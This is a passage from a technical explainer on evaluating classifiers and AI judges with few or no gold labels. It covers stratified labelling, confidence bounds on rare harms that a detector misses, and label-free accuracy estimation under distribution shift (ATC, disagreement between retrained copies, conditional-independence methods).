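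Giving some groups more labels had larger effects, both good and bad. Allocating labels by the scores' stated confidence lowered the squared error for 13 of the 19 systems, in one case by half, but raised it by 72% for another system. The scores in that system's top group were close to 1, so the rule cut the group's labels from 25 to 5, even though people had rejected 23% of the answers in that group. Making the stated probabilities less extreme lowered the error in 20 of 27 tests, and making them more extreme raised it in 26.

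Liu and colleagues also tested active inference, including the version in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025), which guards against bad estimates of uncertainty. This version beat the same procedure with random selection on 18 of the 19 systems, but it beat the simple stratified average on only four. Zrnic and Candès compared their method with random selection, so it might also have saved fewer labels when compared with a stratified sample.

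Using early labels to decide where to collect more can also bias the estimate if the evaluator then averages all the labels in each group. When the first few labels in a group all happen to be "right", the evaluator sees no variation and collects few more there, so those early labels still largely determine the group's average. In Liu and colleagues' tests, one such rule had a bias of up to 1.8 points, and its 95% intervals contained the true value only 75% to 91% of the time.

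Lower error for each system doesn't guarantee a better ranking either. With 100 labels per system, confidence-based allocation led to the wrong winner in 14% of trials, compared with 10% with allocation in proportion to group size. Liu and colleagues recommend starting with the proportional design. With 100 labels on one dataset, five score groups for each kind of task gave a lower error than ten, which made 40 groups and left 30 of them with only two labels each.

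### Labelling for rare failures

Selective labelling helps most when failures are rare and a detector can find many of them. In the earlier example, 0.1% of outputs are harmful, and the detector flags 90% of the harmful outputs and 1% of the harmless ones. In a pool of a million outputs, it flags 10,890, of which 900 are harmful. If experts label every flagged output, they know exactly how many of those are harmful.

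That leaves 989,110 unflagged outputs. Suppose an expert labels 200 of them at random and finds no harm. If a share r of the group were harmful, the chance of this result would be (1 − r)²⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) = 1.5%.

The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the rate in this group is below about 1.5%. (This limit is lower than the top of the two-sided Wilson interval, 1.9%, because it is one-sided.) At a rate of 1.5%, the detector would have missed about 14,700 outputs, 16 times as many as it caught, whereas the true number missed in the example is 100.

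With about 10,900 random labels from the unflagged group, the overall harm rate would have a standard error of 0.01%. This takes about 22,000 labels including those for the flagged outputs, compared with 100,000 for a plain random sample and 93,000 for PPI++. The estimate would still change in large steps, because the unflagged sample would contain only about one harmful output on average, and each one found would count as 91. A third of the time, the sample would contain none, and the upper limit on the group's harm rate would then be 0.03%, or about 270 missed harmful outputs.

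Allocating labels on the assumption that the detector's confidence is accurate could leave the unflagged group with almost none. That group would contain any kind of harm the detector misses.

### New data and no labels

Weights can't help when the evaluator has no gold labels from the data being evaluated. Developers face this whenever a classifier tested on one kind of data starts to receive another, a change known as distribution shift. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* contains the proof, mentioned in the first section, that no method of predicting accuracy from unlabelled data works for every shift. It shows that the old labelled data and the new unlabelled data determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy only if they also determine how likely each label is for every new input.

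Either of two standard assumptions would settle those chances, but they can give different accuracy estimates from the same data, and more verdicts from the judge would not show which is correct. Suppose the judge in the running example passes 67.5% of a new model's outputs instead of 84%. Under the first assumption, covariate shift, 90% of passed outputs and 25% of failed ones are still right, so the new model's accuracy is 69%. Under the second, label shift, the judge passes right outputs and wrong outputs at the same rates as before, so its sensitivity and specificity are unchanged and the new model's accuracy is 50%.

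The same paper proposes a method called average thresholded confidence (ATC), which makes a different assumption. It works in three steps:

1. Measure the classifier's accuracy on old labelled data, say 90%.
2. Find the confidence level that 90% of the old cases exceed, say 0.7.
3. Report the share of new cases that exceed 0.7 as the accuracy on the new data.

The method assumes that the share of cases above the old threshold still matches the share of right answers, even if some confident answers are wrong.

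The tests covered many shifts in images and two in text. The table shows the average error in the predicted accuracy, in percentage points, for ATC and two alternatives. One alternative uses the classifier's average confidence as the estimate of its accuracy. The other trains the classifier twice and uses how often the two copies disagree as the estimate of its error rate.

| New data | Average confidence | Disagreement | ATC |
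| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, newly collected images | 6.9 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| ImageNet, naturally different images | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Handwritten digits, other collections | 14.8 | 24.4 | 3.5 |
| Living things, familiar subtypes | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new subtypes | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Non-living things, familiar subtypes | 16.1 | 16.6 | 10.3 |
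| Non-living things, new subtypes | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

ATC had the smallest error in every row, but its error ranged from under 1 point to over 18. It was largest when the new images showed subtypes of a category that were missing from the training data. For a classifier that is right half the time, estimating accuracy from five gold labels in the new data would give an average error of about 19 points, roughly the same as ATC's in the last row. Without any labels, an evaluator can't tell which row a new dataset resembles.

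The paper also gives a theoretical example in which a classifier uses one reliable feature and one misleading cue that matches the label in most of the old data. ATC still predicts the accuracy exactly if the only change in the new data is that the cue matches the label less often, but it can overestimate the accuracy if the reliable feature also becomes less pronounced.

### Disagreement between retrained copies

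The disagreement method in the table comes from *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (2021), by Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues. They trained pairs of image classifiers on the same data, changing only random details such as the order of the examples. The disagreement rate within a pair was close to the error rate, which was typically 1 to 1.3 times as large, even for classifiers that were wrong more than half the time. This match was not guaranteed, because two classifiers that are each wrong on 10% of cases could disagree on anywhere from 0% to 20% of cases.

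Jiang and colleagues prove that the two rates are equal on average if the whole collection of possible copies is well calibrated. With two classes, the reason is short. Take all the cases where a share s of the copies answer "yes". Calibration means that the true answer is "yes" for a share s of these cases. Two random copies disagree if one answers "yes" and the other "no", which has probability

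s(1 − s) + (1 − s)s = 2s(1 − s).

A random copy is wrong if it answers "yes" and the truth is "no", or the reverse. This has the same probability, because the truth is "yes" exactly as often as a copy answers "yes".

The equality fails when the copies share mistakes. Suppose 90% of the copies answer "yes" on each of a set of cases, but "yes" is correct for only 70% of those cases. On average, two copies disagree on 18% of the cases, but each copy is wrong on 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 34%.

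Shift can cause this kind of overconfidence. Jiang and colleagues trained classifiers on one of four styles of picture (photographs, art, cartoons and sketches) and tested them on the others. For classifiers pretrained on a large collection of photographs, disagreement roughly matched error for most pairs of training and test styles. The exceptions were classifiers trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, and those trained on sketches and tested on photographs.

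Kirsch and Gal (2022) object in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that calibration can get worse as disagreement rises, which is when an evaluator most needs the estimate. Checking calibration on new data also requires gold labels. The large errors for Amazon reviews and handwritten digits in the table support their concern.

The method is also hard to apply to large language models, because training a second copy costs far more than labelling a few hundred outputs.

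### Independence that survives the shift

*Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (Steinhardt and Liang, 2016) assumes that each input splits into three parts, or views, that are conditionally independent given the true label. It makes no assumption about how far the new data differ from the old. The predictions based on each view then take the place of one classifier's predictions in the three-classifier identity.

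The identity works with right and wrong verdicts, but Steinhardt and Liang wanted to estimate losses that also depend on a model's confidence. Their model gives every class a score from each of three views and adds the scores. From unlabelled data, they calculate the average products of scores from different views. Independence links these averages to the share of each class and to each view's average scores when a given class is the true one. Solving for these unknowns gives the model's average loss. Unlike the mixture models of the earlier section, the method does not assume a shape for the score distributions.

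Steinhardt and Liang tested the calculation on images built to satisfy the assumption. For each image, they chose a digit, took three random handwritten examples of it, and drew every third pixel from each example. They trained a classifier on normal images and then dimmed the edges of the test images by increasing amounts. With 10,000 unlabelled test images, the estimated loss followed the true loss closely as the images became darker. The test shows that the calculation works under a large shift, but not whether real data satisfy the assumption.

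Even when the digit is known, the parts of a handwritten image may not be independent. People write the digit 4 in more than one way, so one part of an image of a 4 gives information about the other parts. The method can allow for this if the parts are independent within each style of writing and their scores are informative enough to separate the styles. Steinhardt and Liang left open how much dependence the method could tolerate in general. The evidence on shared mistakes suggests that AI judges reading the same output would have the same problem.

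As with agreement among classifiers, the unlabelled data don't identify which class is which. Steinhardt and Liang match the classes in whichever way gives the model the lowest loss, so a model that labelled every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 would appear to make no errors.
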